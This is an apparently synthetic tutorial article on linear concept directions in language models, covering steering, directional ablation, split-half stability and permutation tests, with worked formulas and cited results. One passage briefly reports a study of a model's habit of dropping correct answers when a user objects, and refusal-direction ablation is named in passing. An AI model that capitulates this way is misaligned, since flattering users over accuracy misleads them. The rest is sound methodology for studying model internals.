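# Reproducibility tests for linear concept directions, and what they show about causal effect

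## Linear concept directions and the claims made about them

A linear concept direction is a single vector that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as truth or refusal, inside a language model. To estimate one, they run the model on some inputs that show the concept and some that lack it, record the numbers the model computes internally, and find the line along which the two groups differ. They use the vector to detect the concept in new inputs or to push the model's behaviour towards it. Many also conclude that the model itself represents the concept along that line.

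A model's internal vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a modest set of examples will yield some direction that separates the groups even when the labels are meaningless. To check whether a direction is more than noise, researchers may estimate it on separate halves of the data and compare the results (split-half stability), or repeat the estimate with scrambled labels and see whether the real labels do better (a permutation null). Passing either check is evidence about the estimate, but it is harder to settle whether it is also evidence about the model's behaviour. Much of the work on that question consists of recent preprints on small and mid-sized open models.

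### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. At each token position, it passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of this vector as the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

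An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. It has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early open model, and several thousand in larger models.

Layers pass information to one another through the stream. *Talking Heads* traced one case in detail, in which earlier layers write a feature into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read it. But later layers may not read everything that earlier layers write. Unread information remains in the activation, where an outside observer can still find it.

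### From paired prompts to a direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models distinguish true statements from false ones. One of their prompts contains the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes it true. The two prompts form a contrastive pair, which is a pair of inputs meant to differ only in the concept of interest.

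They also differ in the city, so a single pair cannot separate truth from whatever the model computes about Toronto. Averaging over many pairs largely cancels the differences specific to each city, because they point in different directions. But anything that always accompanies the label remains in the average. If the positive answer to a multiple-choice question were always option A, the average difference would partly encode the letter A, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised the letters.

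Researchers must also choose which layer and token position to read activations from. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those just before the model's answer. They read from the second group because they reasoned that it summarizes the whole statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used layer 15 at the full stop.

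Write h(x) for the activation at the chosen layer and position when the model processes input x. For pair i, with positive input x_i⁺ and negative input x_i⁻, the calculation is:

d_i = h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)

d = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N) / N

v = d / ‖d‖

N is the number of pairs and ‖d‖ is the length of d, so v has length one. The average of the differences equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, which is why the method is called difference of means. The same subtraction works when the examples do not come in pairs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early form of the method with a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the averaged version and criticised the single-pair method as sensitive to the choice of prompts.

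A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights until the sum predicts the label as well as possible, then scale the weight vector to length one to get the probe's direction.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, which also varies across the statements, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression finds a vector tilted away from the truth direction, which improves classification by keeping the unrelated feature from interfering. The difference of means still points along the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements.

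### Comparing directions and scoring examples

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u·v multiplies the matching entries of u and v and adds the products. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions chosen uniformly at random are almost always close to perpendicular.

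Researchers test whether a direction v separates labelled examples by taking each activation's dot product with v as its score and computing the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a case where both numbers are needed. They trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on several question sets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another set, HaluEval, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08. Both sets therefore contain a readable signal for correctness,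 but the two signals lie in nearly orthogonal directions.

### Steering and directional ablation

None of these measurements changes anything in the model. Interventions do. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes the component of the activation along the direction, for v of length one:

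h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), while ablation gives (0, 4). For a different input with activation (−1, 4), steering gives (1, 4) and ablation again gives (0, 4). Steering preserves the differences between inputs because it shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes their differences along v. Later layers could add the component back, so researchers often ablate at every layer. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation may produce activations that never normally occur in the model, and that some models then output nonsense.

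Any large enough intervention will disturb a model, so a direction counts as causally effective when intervening along it changes the target behaviour more than intervening along suitable control directions does. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors produced a mean gain of 0.124 in the targeted behaviour (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). Gains were near zero for three kinds of control vector: vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts to the same degree. The direction tested in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, did not meet the standard. Removing it had no clear effect, and removing a control direction had an effect at least as large.

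### Four claims

Researchers make four claims about linear concept directions. A direction is reproducible if a fresh sample of the same kind of examples would yield nearly the same vector. It is readable if scores along it recover the label on new examples. The model uses it if the model's ordinary computation depends on the component along it. It gives control if pushing the model's activations along it changes behaviour in the intended way.

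The claims are conflated partly because they all rest on one idea, the linear representation hypothesis. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes it as the postulate that networks encode high-level concepts as directions or subspaces in their activations. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also includes control in the hypothesis: because concepts correspond to directions, adding a concept's vector can control the model. This version combines a claim that concepts can be read from activations with a claim that they can be used to control the model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

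Each claim about a concept direction needs its own evidence, as the correctness direction of Cho and colleagues shows. To test reproducibility, one would divide the TruthfulQA questions in two, estimate a direction from each half and compute the cosine between them. The low cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions is a reason to hesitate before calling either one "the" correctness direction, but it does not count against reproducibility in this sense because HaluEval is a different source of examples. Readability has direct support, since the probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on held-out questions across eleven models.

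The claim of control also has support, though the effect is modest. Cho and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on 617 held-out questions. The share of wrong answers fell from 61% at the most negative strength to 52% at the most positive, compared with 56% without steering. Steering along random directions changed the rate by 0.8 percentage points, and steering along directions perpendicular to the probe's changed it by 0.3.

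The evidence that models use linear concept directions is weaker than it appears. Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction and call it necessary because their detector's AUROC then dropped to about 0.5 in all five models they tested. This shows that the detector fails without the direction. To show that the model relies on it, one would have to erase it while the model answers questions and count the errors.

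### How the claims come apart

Readability and control diverge even between directions for the same concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, estimated directions for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. As detectors, the difference of means and the linear probe were indistinguishable, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. For steering, a language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on whether it showed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The difference of means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. (Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, so neither was much of a steering method.)

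Marks and Tegmark had found a similar split. They measured effects on a scale where 0 means that the intervention had no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using directions derived from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 for turning false into true, while logistic regression scored 0.13. The two methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their scores for the intervention were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

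A label can also be decodable from a model's activations when the model does not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process nested brackets, a task whose correct solution is known exactly. It decodes three quantities from the activations: the nesting depth, a distance, and the identity of the bracket due to close next. Removing the subspaces for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the model's attention to the bracket due to close next destroyed performance. The comparison is a little uneven because the two interventions differ in kind, but the near-zero effect of removing depth and distance does not depend on the comparison.

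The result of removing a direction can contradict the explanation that prompted the removal. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) decoded a direction that separated repeated from non-repeated items in a 160-million-parameter model, at a stage of training when the model performed worse than chance. If the direction caused the wrong answers, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when four times as much was subtracted.

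### Control handles and represented variables

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that even when steering works and beats its controls, this does not show that the vector is the model's internal variable for the concept. They sort evidence by the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not by itself support claims at the next. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. Steering that induces refusal shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, which gives researchers what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. The vector may still mix several concepts, be one of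 many that would have worked, or rely on a shortcut that the model does not use without steering. To show that it corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation, they would want it to transfer to other kinds of input, act specifically on the concept, and combine with the rest of the computation as such a variable should.

Marks and Tegmark's results include a direction that has a causal effect but whose label is doubtful. As a baseline, they estimated a direction from text that makes no factual claims, contrasting passages that end in the most likely next token with passages that end in the 100th most likely. Adding this direction in the 13-billion-parameter model still moved false statements about Spanish vocabulary 0.70 of the way to being treated as true. They suggest this happened because probable statements in the vocabulary set are nearly always true, with a correlation of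 0.95. Someone who saw only the steering result could easily have reported a truth direction.

Loose wording of this kind seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They classified claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure describes how researchers write. They attribute the problem more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

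Evidence that a direction is reproducible cannot by itself show that the model uses it or that it gives control over the model. Split-half stability and permutation nulls need only stored activations and labels, so they can be computed without altering the model and observing its behavior. Reproducibility could still be a useful predictor if directions that pass these checks were causally effective much more often than directions that fail, but only experiments can establish that. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports a discouraging case from a search for a direction behind a model's habit of dropping correct answers when a user objects. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the search found a direction that beat its permutation null, but removing it had no detectable effect.

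## Split-half stability of a direction

Split-half stability measures how much a direction depends on the particular examples used to estimate it. Ideally, researchers would re-estimate the direction on a fresh sample of pairs from the same source. They seldom have one, so they split their existing sample in half and estimate the direction separately from each half.

### The procedure

1. Shuffle the N contrastive pairs and divide them into two halves of m = N/2 pairs.
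2. Compute the difference of means on each half, which gives two vectors, a and b.
3. Take the cosine between a and b.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the cosines.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) applies the split-half test to sentiment directions, using 100 pairs per language and 100 random splits. The pairs cover 25 topics, with four pairs per topic, and each split keeps all four pairs on a topic in the same half. Pairs on the same topic are likely to share vocabulary and other quirks. If they were divided between the halves, these quirks would make the two directions more similar, and the similarity would be mistaken for agreement about sentiment.

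Averaging over many splits keeps the result from depending on a single random split. Every split reuses the same N pairs, so the spread of the 100 cosines is not a confidence interval for what a new dataset would give.

### The expected cosine

Let μ be the average difference over all the pairs that the source could produce. Each pair's difference is μ plus a deviation of its own:

d_i = μ + e_i

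The deviations average zero and have covariance matrix Σ. The trace tr(Σ), which is the sum of the variances of all the entries, measures the total noise in one pair. Averaging m independent pairs keeps μ and divides the noise variance by m. Write ē_A and ē_B for the averaged deviations in the two halves. Then

a·b = ‖μ‖² + μ·ē_A + μ·ē_B + ē_A·ē_B

The last three terms average zero because the halves have no pairs in common. The squared length of a or b, on the other hand, averages ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/m, since random deviations tend to make a vector longer. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, all these quantities stay close to their averages, and

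cos(a, b) ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/m)

If ‖μ‖ = 1 and tr(Σ) = 25, a typical pair deviates from the mean difference by five times the length of that difference. With 20 pairs, each half has 10, and the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 0.29. The expected cosine rises to 0.80 with 200 pairs and 0.98 with 2,000.

How much the cosine varies between datasets depends on how many dimensions the noise is spread across. If the noise in this example were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the cosine for 20 pairs would vary by about 0.03 from one dataset to the next. If it all lay in one dimension, the term ē_A·ē_B alone would have a standard deviation of 2.5, compared with a signal of 1, and a single dataset could give almost any cosine. Real activations fall between these cases because of anisotropy, the concentration of variance in a few directions.

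When μ is zero, the expected cosine is also zero. If every direction is equally likely, the cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. Even the 0.29 from 20 pairs is eight standard deviations above chance for 768 dimensions. Anisotropy makes the actual standard deviation larger, often by a lot.

### Any consistent difference passes

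As m grows, tr(Σ)/m shrinks towards zero and the cosine approaches 1, whatever the length of μ, provided that it isn't exactly zero. A weaker difference only needs more pairs. Rearranging the formula gives the number per half needed to reach a cosine of r:

m ≈ (r / (1 − r)) × tr(Σ) / ‖μ‖²

In the running example, reaching a split-half cosine of 0.80 takes 100 pairs per half. If μ were a tenth as long, it would take 10,000 per half, which is feasible when a language model writes the pairs. A high split-half cosine therefore depends as much on sample size as on the strength of the difference, so the result is incomplete without the number of pairs.

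The formula also doesn't account for what causes μ. If every positive prompt is a few words longer than its partner, length will contribute consistently to the difference in both halves. To guard against this confound, the sentiment study estimates a separate direction for length by contrasting pairs above and below the median word count. It then considers only layers where the absolute cosine between the length and sentiment directions is below 0.15, and picks the one with the best split-half agreement. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only for confounds that researchers have already identified.

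Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that a concept direction can be stable across halves of one writer's text yet change when the writer changes. Two language models wrote contrastive text for six concepts from identical prompts. The researchers used each writer's text to estimate a direction for each concept in a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is a language model that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Within one writer's text, the split-half cosines ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Between writers, the mean cosine was 0.67. The cosine was 0.95 for creativity, 0.78 for fluency and −0.25 for repetition, so the two repetition directions pointed partly in opposite ways, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection. Presumably each writer expressed the concept in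 its own consistent style, which was present in both halves of its text. For the same reason, a random split would not detect the effect of any prompt wrapper that differs consistently between positive and negative examples.

### Correcting for half-sized samples

Each half contains only half the data, so the split-half cosine r understates the stability of the direction that researchers actually use, which comes from all N pairs. The Spearman–Brown correction, a formula from psychological testing, adjusts for this:

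R = 2r / (1 + r)

Substituting the expected cosine for r gives R = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/N), which is the cosine to expect between two directions from separate samples of N pairs each. The cosine to expect between the full-sample direction and μ is √R, which is higher than R because only one of the two vectors contains noise.

| Pairs in all | Split-half cosine r | Two full samples, R | Full sample and μ, √R |
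|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 20 pairs, the directions from two halves can look barely related even when the direction from the full dataset is already fairly close to μ. But μ is the average difference over pairs from that source, including any confounds. A √R near 1 means that more pairs of the same kind would hardly change the vector.

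The gap between r and √R explains a result in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which compares people's answers with predictions from language models. On differences in answers by ideology, two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.35 across questions, while one model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at 0.47. The model's correlation was higher because its predictions have no sampling noise of their own. By the same formulas, a perfect prediction would correlate with a half-sample at √0.35, or about 0.59.

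Some splits of weak data give a negative r, which has no real square root. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to average the corrected values over many splits, replace a negative average with zero, and then take the square root.

### The split-half cosine as a ceiling

Split-half cosines also help compare two different directions. Eldagla and colleagues could attribute the difference between the writers' repetition directions to the writers, rather than to sampling noise, because the split-half cosines within each writer's text were so high. For creativity, the cosine between writers was 0.95, close to the within-writer values of 0.96 and 0.98, so sampling noise could explain much of the small difference.

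*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026) used a ceiling of this kind to test whether models process the meaning of a stated cost. Four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, classified patients' diabetes risk as high or low after a prompt that gave the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm. One difference-of-means direction captured the change in activations when missed diagnoses went from 2 to 20 times as costly as false alarms, and another captured the change when false alarms went from 2 to 20 times as costly as missed diagnoses. These changes should push the decision in opposite ways, so the two directions should diverge or even oppose each other if a model combines the number with its meaning, but would be the same if it registers only the larger number.

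Two noisy estimates of the same direction will have a cosine below 1. To find out how high it could be, Liu and colleagues split the patients in the training set into halves, estimated the same cost direction in each half, and used the cosine between the two estimates as a ceiling. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the cosine between the cost directions for the two errors stayed close to this ceiling through the first 30 layers, then fell to around 0.8. The early layers seem to represent the size of the number mostly regardless of which error it describes.

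A more exact version of the comparison follows from the formula above. If two directions have population cosine ρ, corrected reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and independent noise, then

observed cosine ≈ ρ √(R₁R₂)

Dividing the observed cosine by √(R₁R₂) gives an estimate of ρ. Suppose two concepts each have 200 pairs like those in the running example, and their full-sample directions have a cosine of 0.80. Dividing by 0.89 gives an estimate of 0.90 for ρ. Dividing by the uncorrected split-half value of 0.80 would give 1, wrongly implying that the directions are identical. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) compares measurements of a model's attention heads using half-sample reliabilities without the correction, so it treats the adjusted figure as a diagnostic and does not treat the ceiling as a strict bound.

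The division also becomes erratic when a reliability is near zero, as *Measured or Real?* (2026) warns about the equivalent correction for correlations. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* calls an effect unresolvable if its split-half reliability is below 0.3, and does not treat a low correlation for such an effect as evidence of no association. The cut-off is a convention, but the reasoning also applies to directions, because two badly estimated directions will have a low cosine even if they estimate the same thing.

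The requirement of independent noise is easy to violate. Liu and colleagues estimated both cost directions from the same patients, so any peculiarity of those patients affects both directions and raises the cosine between them. The halves used to calculate the ceiling have no patients in common. With 768 patients, the effect is probably small. It was large in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which estimates emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of only ten speakers. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices.

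Building each direction from five speakers and comparing it with directions from the other five removed that part. The angry directions from the two halves then had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, compared with 0.60 between angry and surprise. The happy directions had a cosine of 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.59 between happy and surprise. For sadness, the cosine between halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. The angry direction was therefore almost as similar to the surprise direction as to the angry direction from the other speakers, even though a cosine of 0.65 seems fairly high in a large activation space.

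### Bootstraps and seeds

Bootstrapping also imitates fresh samples. Researchers draw N pairs from the N available, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. They estimate a direction from each sample and measure how much the directions vary. The method suits confidence intervals, but the cosine between two bootstrap directions is a poor substitute for the split-half cosine because the samples share many pairs.

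The same approximation gives the size of the problem. Bootstrap samples scatter around the average of the observed pairs. Even when there is no real difference (μ = 0), that average has a squared length of about tr(Σ)/N. Resampling adds noise of the same size, so two bootstrap directions then have an expected cosine of about 0.5. In the running example with 20 pairs, the bootstrap cosine would be about 0.64, while the split-half cosine is 0.29.

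What researchers resample determines which variation they measure. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how the neurons of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model respond to Python constructs. He generated the prompts for each construct twice, using the same eight core pieces of code with different surroundings. He converted the cosine between the two resulting profiles into a distance, √(2(1 − cos)), and used it as the unit of noise. Because both sets of prompts share their cores, this unit reflects only variation in the surroundings. He therefore also bootstrapped over the cores to capture the variation between them.

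Changing the random seed keeps the data fixed and varies only the randomness of the fitting procedure. The difference of means has no such randomness, so its cosine across seeds is always 1. For directions trained iteratively, comparing seeds helps show whether training has converged. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a direction that predicts which of two responses users prefer. Across ten seeds, the mean cosine was 0.82 after 1,500 training steps and 0.9999 after 10,000.

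They also varied the division of the data into training and test sets, which gave a mean cosine of 0.86 over five divisions. These training sets overlapped heavily, since each contained three fifths of the conversation turns. When they fitted the direction separately on two non-overlapping halves of the users, the cosine was 0.37. The same direction had looked almost perfectly stable when only the seed varied.

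### The variance of concept activation vectors

The fullest mathematical treatment of sampling noise concerns concept activation vectors, which researchers developed in 2018, chiefly for image classifiers. Such a vector separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured its variability by the trace of its covariance matrix, the same quantity as tr(Σ)/m above. They proved that this variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, whether the vector comes from logistic regression or a difference of means. For a difference of means, the variance is tr(Σ_z)/N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the random examples' activations.

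In their experiments, N ranged from 10 to 300, and the decline was close to 1/N for image, tabular, text and image-and-text models, including a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. On the tabular data, the difference of means gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing time. (Whether steering vectors converge at sample sizes that people actually use is a separate, empirical matter.)

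Their theorem holds the concept examples fixed and lets only the random ones vary. That is realistic, because labelled examples are expensive and a typical concept in a widely used image dataset has about 50 of them. But it leaves out part of the uncertainty. With n₁ random examples and n₂ concept examples, both freshly drawn, the variance of the difference of means is

tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₂)/n₂

Increasing n₁ alone shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change the second. A vector built from 50 pictures of stripes and a million random pictures may look completely stable across new draws of the random pictures, yet still change with a different set of 50 stripe pictures.

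Conclusions drawn from a stable vector can still be unstable. To judge whether a concept matters for a class, researchers compute how each input's class score would change with a small step along the vector, and report the fraction of inputs whose score would rise. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this fraction often stopped falling as N grew, even though the vector itself kept getting more stable. They attribute this to inputs for which the change is close to zero, since a small movement of the vector can flip its sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose replacing the sign with a smooth function, so that an input with a change near zero counts as about half.

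### Stable scores from an unstable vector

Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into groups of 470 and 471 and fitted a preference direction to each group's choices between responses. The cosine between the two directions was 0.372, with a spread of 0.074, but the scores they assigned to held-out pairs of responses correlated at 0.924. On the second group's held-out pairs, the first group's direction predicted the preferred response 66.97% of the time, compared with 67.17% for the second group's own direction.

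This can happen because a score depends only on the parts of a direction along which the inputs vary. For example, the unit directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0.28. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated, the scores correlate at 0.96. The directions have opposite signs on the second axis, but the inputs vary too little along it for this to affect the scores much. This happens readily with anisotropic activations.

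The correlation of 0.924 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scores can correlate strongly even when the directions are nearly orthogonal. In a separate fit on the same dataset, the preference direction had a cosine of only 0.05 with the direction that the reward model originally used for scoring, but their scores still correlated at 0.75. Those two directions were not interchangeable, since one correctly predicted 70.5% of held-out preferences and the other 63.6%. The near-identical accuracy of the two user groups' directions is therefore better evidence than the correlation that they are interchangeable.

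For detection, agreement between scores may be enough. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) tested only that kind of stability. It split each person's written description of their mood in two and scored both halves along a fixed difference-of-means axis. For steering, the vector itself has to be stable, because the intervention adds all of it to the activations. Two directions that rank every input the same way may still shift the activations differently, along dimensions that hardly vary across ordinary inputs.

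## Permutation tests for a direction

Any method that fits a direction to labelled examples will return one, even if the labels are meaningless. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers, notes that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector. Such a vector can seem to work on the data used to fit it. Suppose the running example (a mean difference of length 1 and a noise variance of 25 per pair) has 200 pairs, with the noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. If a coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as positive, the difference of means still scores the supposed positive above its partner in about 91% of the pairs. On new pairs labelled the same way, it would do so half the time.

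A permutation test shows how well meaningless labels do on the same data, so that researchers can judge whether the real labels do better.

### From t-tests to label permutation

Kim and colleagues' TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the fraction of images in a class, such as zebras, whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly along the vector for a concept, such as stripes. To guard against meaningless vectors, they trained the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

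With so many runs, a t-test will detect tiny departures from 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors away. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which every run uses the same concept images and only the random images change. More runs therefore cannot average out the peculiarities of the concept images. The paper replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with a measured baseline, the scores from vectors that separate one random set of images from another, but the concept runs still share one set of concept images.

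Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the t-test with a permutation test in their method, RCAV. They shuffled the labels on the concept images and trained a new vector on the shuffled labels, and they repeated this 500 times. A concept passes if few of the vectors from shuffled labels have a score as extreme as the real vector's. They also changed how the score is computed. They added a step of fixed length along the vector to the current activation, ran the rest of the network, and counted the images for which the class probability rose, instead of using the slope at that activation.

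The RCAV paper measured false positives on two classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts being tested, aprons for colour and great white sharks for texture. It assumed the concepts had no effect on these classes and counted every significant result as a false positive. The tests covered five layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. After correction for multiple tests, the original method with its t-test had a false-positive rate of 100% for both classes, and RCAV had a rate of 0%. Before correction, RCAV's rates were 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks.

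Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that GoogLeNet may use colour to recognise an apron, so some of these "false" positives may be true. They considered using an untrained network, where the right answer is known, but concept vectors often separate images less well there, and a low false-positive rate might not carry over to trained networks.

The comparison of 100% with 0% also changes the score and the test together. For sharks and texture, Pfau and colleagues separated the two, using p-values without correction:

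| Significance test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/15, which would fit three textures tested at five layers, so 13% is probably two results out of 15. Shuffling labels lowered the rate under both scores and accounts for most of RCAV's advantage. But 60% is far above the 5% expected from a valid test with nothing to find. The shark score may depend on texture after all. Or the rate may be high because the shuffled vectors represent no texture. A vector for a real texture could move the shark score more consistently than a meaningless vector does, even if texture has no special tie to sharks.

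A test that never rejects the null hypothesis would also have a false-positive rate of 0%. Pfau and colleagues checked for this by repeating two experiments from the TCAV paper, which also have no known right answer. Their test still gave significant results at some layers.

### The procedure

The same test works for concept directions in language models, and the statistic need not involve the model's output.

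1. Choose a statistic, such as the length of the mean difference or the AUROC on held-out examples, and compute it with the real labels.
2. Scramble the labels.
3. Repeat the whole estimate with the scrambled labels, including any tuning or choice of layer, and compute the statistic again.
4. Do this B times and count the exceedances, which are the scrambled labellings that do at least as well as the real one.
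5. Compute p = (1 + exceedances) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the real labelling, which is one of the possible labellings. If the label doesn't matter and every labelling was equally likely, the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic and any sample size, without assuming a normal distribution.

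Pfau and colleagues did not add 1 to the numerator and denominator, so their formula can return a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With the 1s added, the smallest possible p-value from 500 draws is 1/501, or about 0.002. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this limit for its own tests, which use the same counting rule to compare a direction with 500 random directions. Using few shuffles also makes the p-value imprecise. With 500 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.01.

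For contrastive pairs, the natural way to scramble is to swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, which flips the sign of d_i for those pairs. The squared length of the mean difference shows what this does. It splits into two sums:

‖d‖² = (1/N²) Σ ‖d_i‖² + (1/N²) Σ d_i·d_j  (the second sum over i ≠ j)

The first sum contains only the lengths of the individual differences. Flipping a sign does not change a length, so this sum is the same for every scrambling. In the running example, the squared lengths average 1 + 25 = 26, so with 200 pairs the first sum contributes 26/200 = 0.13. The second sum measures how much different pairs agree. Its products average ‖μ‖² = 1 with the real labels, which adds 0.995, and zero with random signs.

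The expected squared length is therefore 1.125 with the real labels and 0.13 with scrambled ones. If the noise is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the scrambled values have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the real value is about a hundred standard deviations above their mean.

The result is still clear with 20 pairs. The expected value is 2.25 for the real labels and 1.30 for scrambled labels. The scrambled values have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the real value is about ten standard deviations higher. The split-half cosine for the same 20 pairs is only 0.29. The permutation test detects whether the pairs agree at all, which takes much less data than finding the direction precisely.

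The right baseline for 1.125 is 0.13 rather than zero, because a squared length cannot be negative and noise adds to it. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, makes the same argument about a distance that political scientists use to compare the preferences of two groups. Two finite samples from one population almost never match exactly, so the distance between them is positive even when the groups do not differ. Hung recommends a permutation baseline and warns that a bootstrap interval cannot replace it, because resampling reproduces the noise already in the data. In the running example with no real difference (μ = 0) and 200 pairs, the squared length averages 0.125 and its bootstrap values average about 0.25, so a bootstrap interval could easily exclude zero.

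### Choosing how to scramble

Researchers can shuffle labels across all examples, shuffle them only among examples with the same question, or flip them within pairs. The choice determines what the shuffled data share with the real data, and therefore which differences the test can detect.

Free shuffling ignores the pairing, which makes the test less sensitive when topics vary widely. Suppose the pairs in the running example are about very different topics, so that the pair averages have a total variance of 90. With the real labels, every topic appears once on each side and cancels. Free shuffling puts both members of some pairs on the same side, so the topics no longer cancel, and the expected squared length under scrambling rises from 0.13 to about 0.97. The real value is still 1.125, so a difference that sign flips would easily detect is now much closer to the null.

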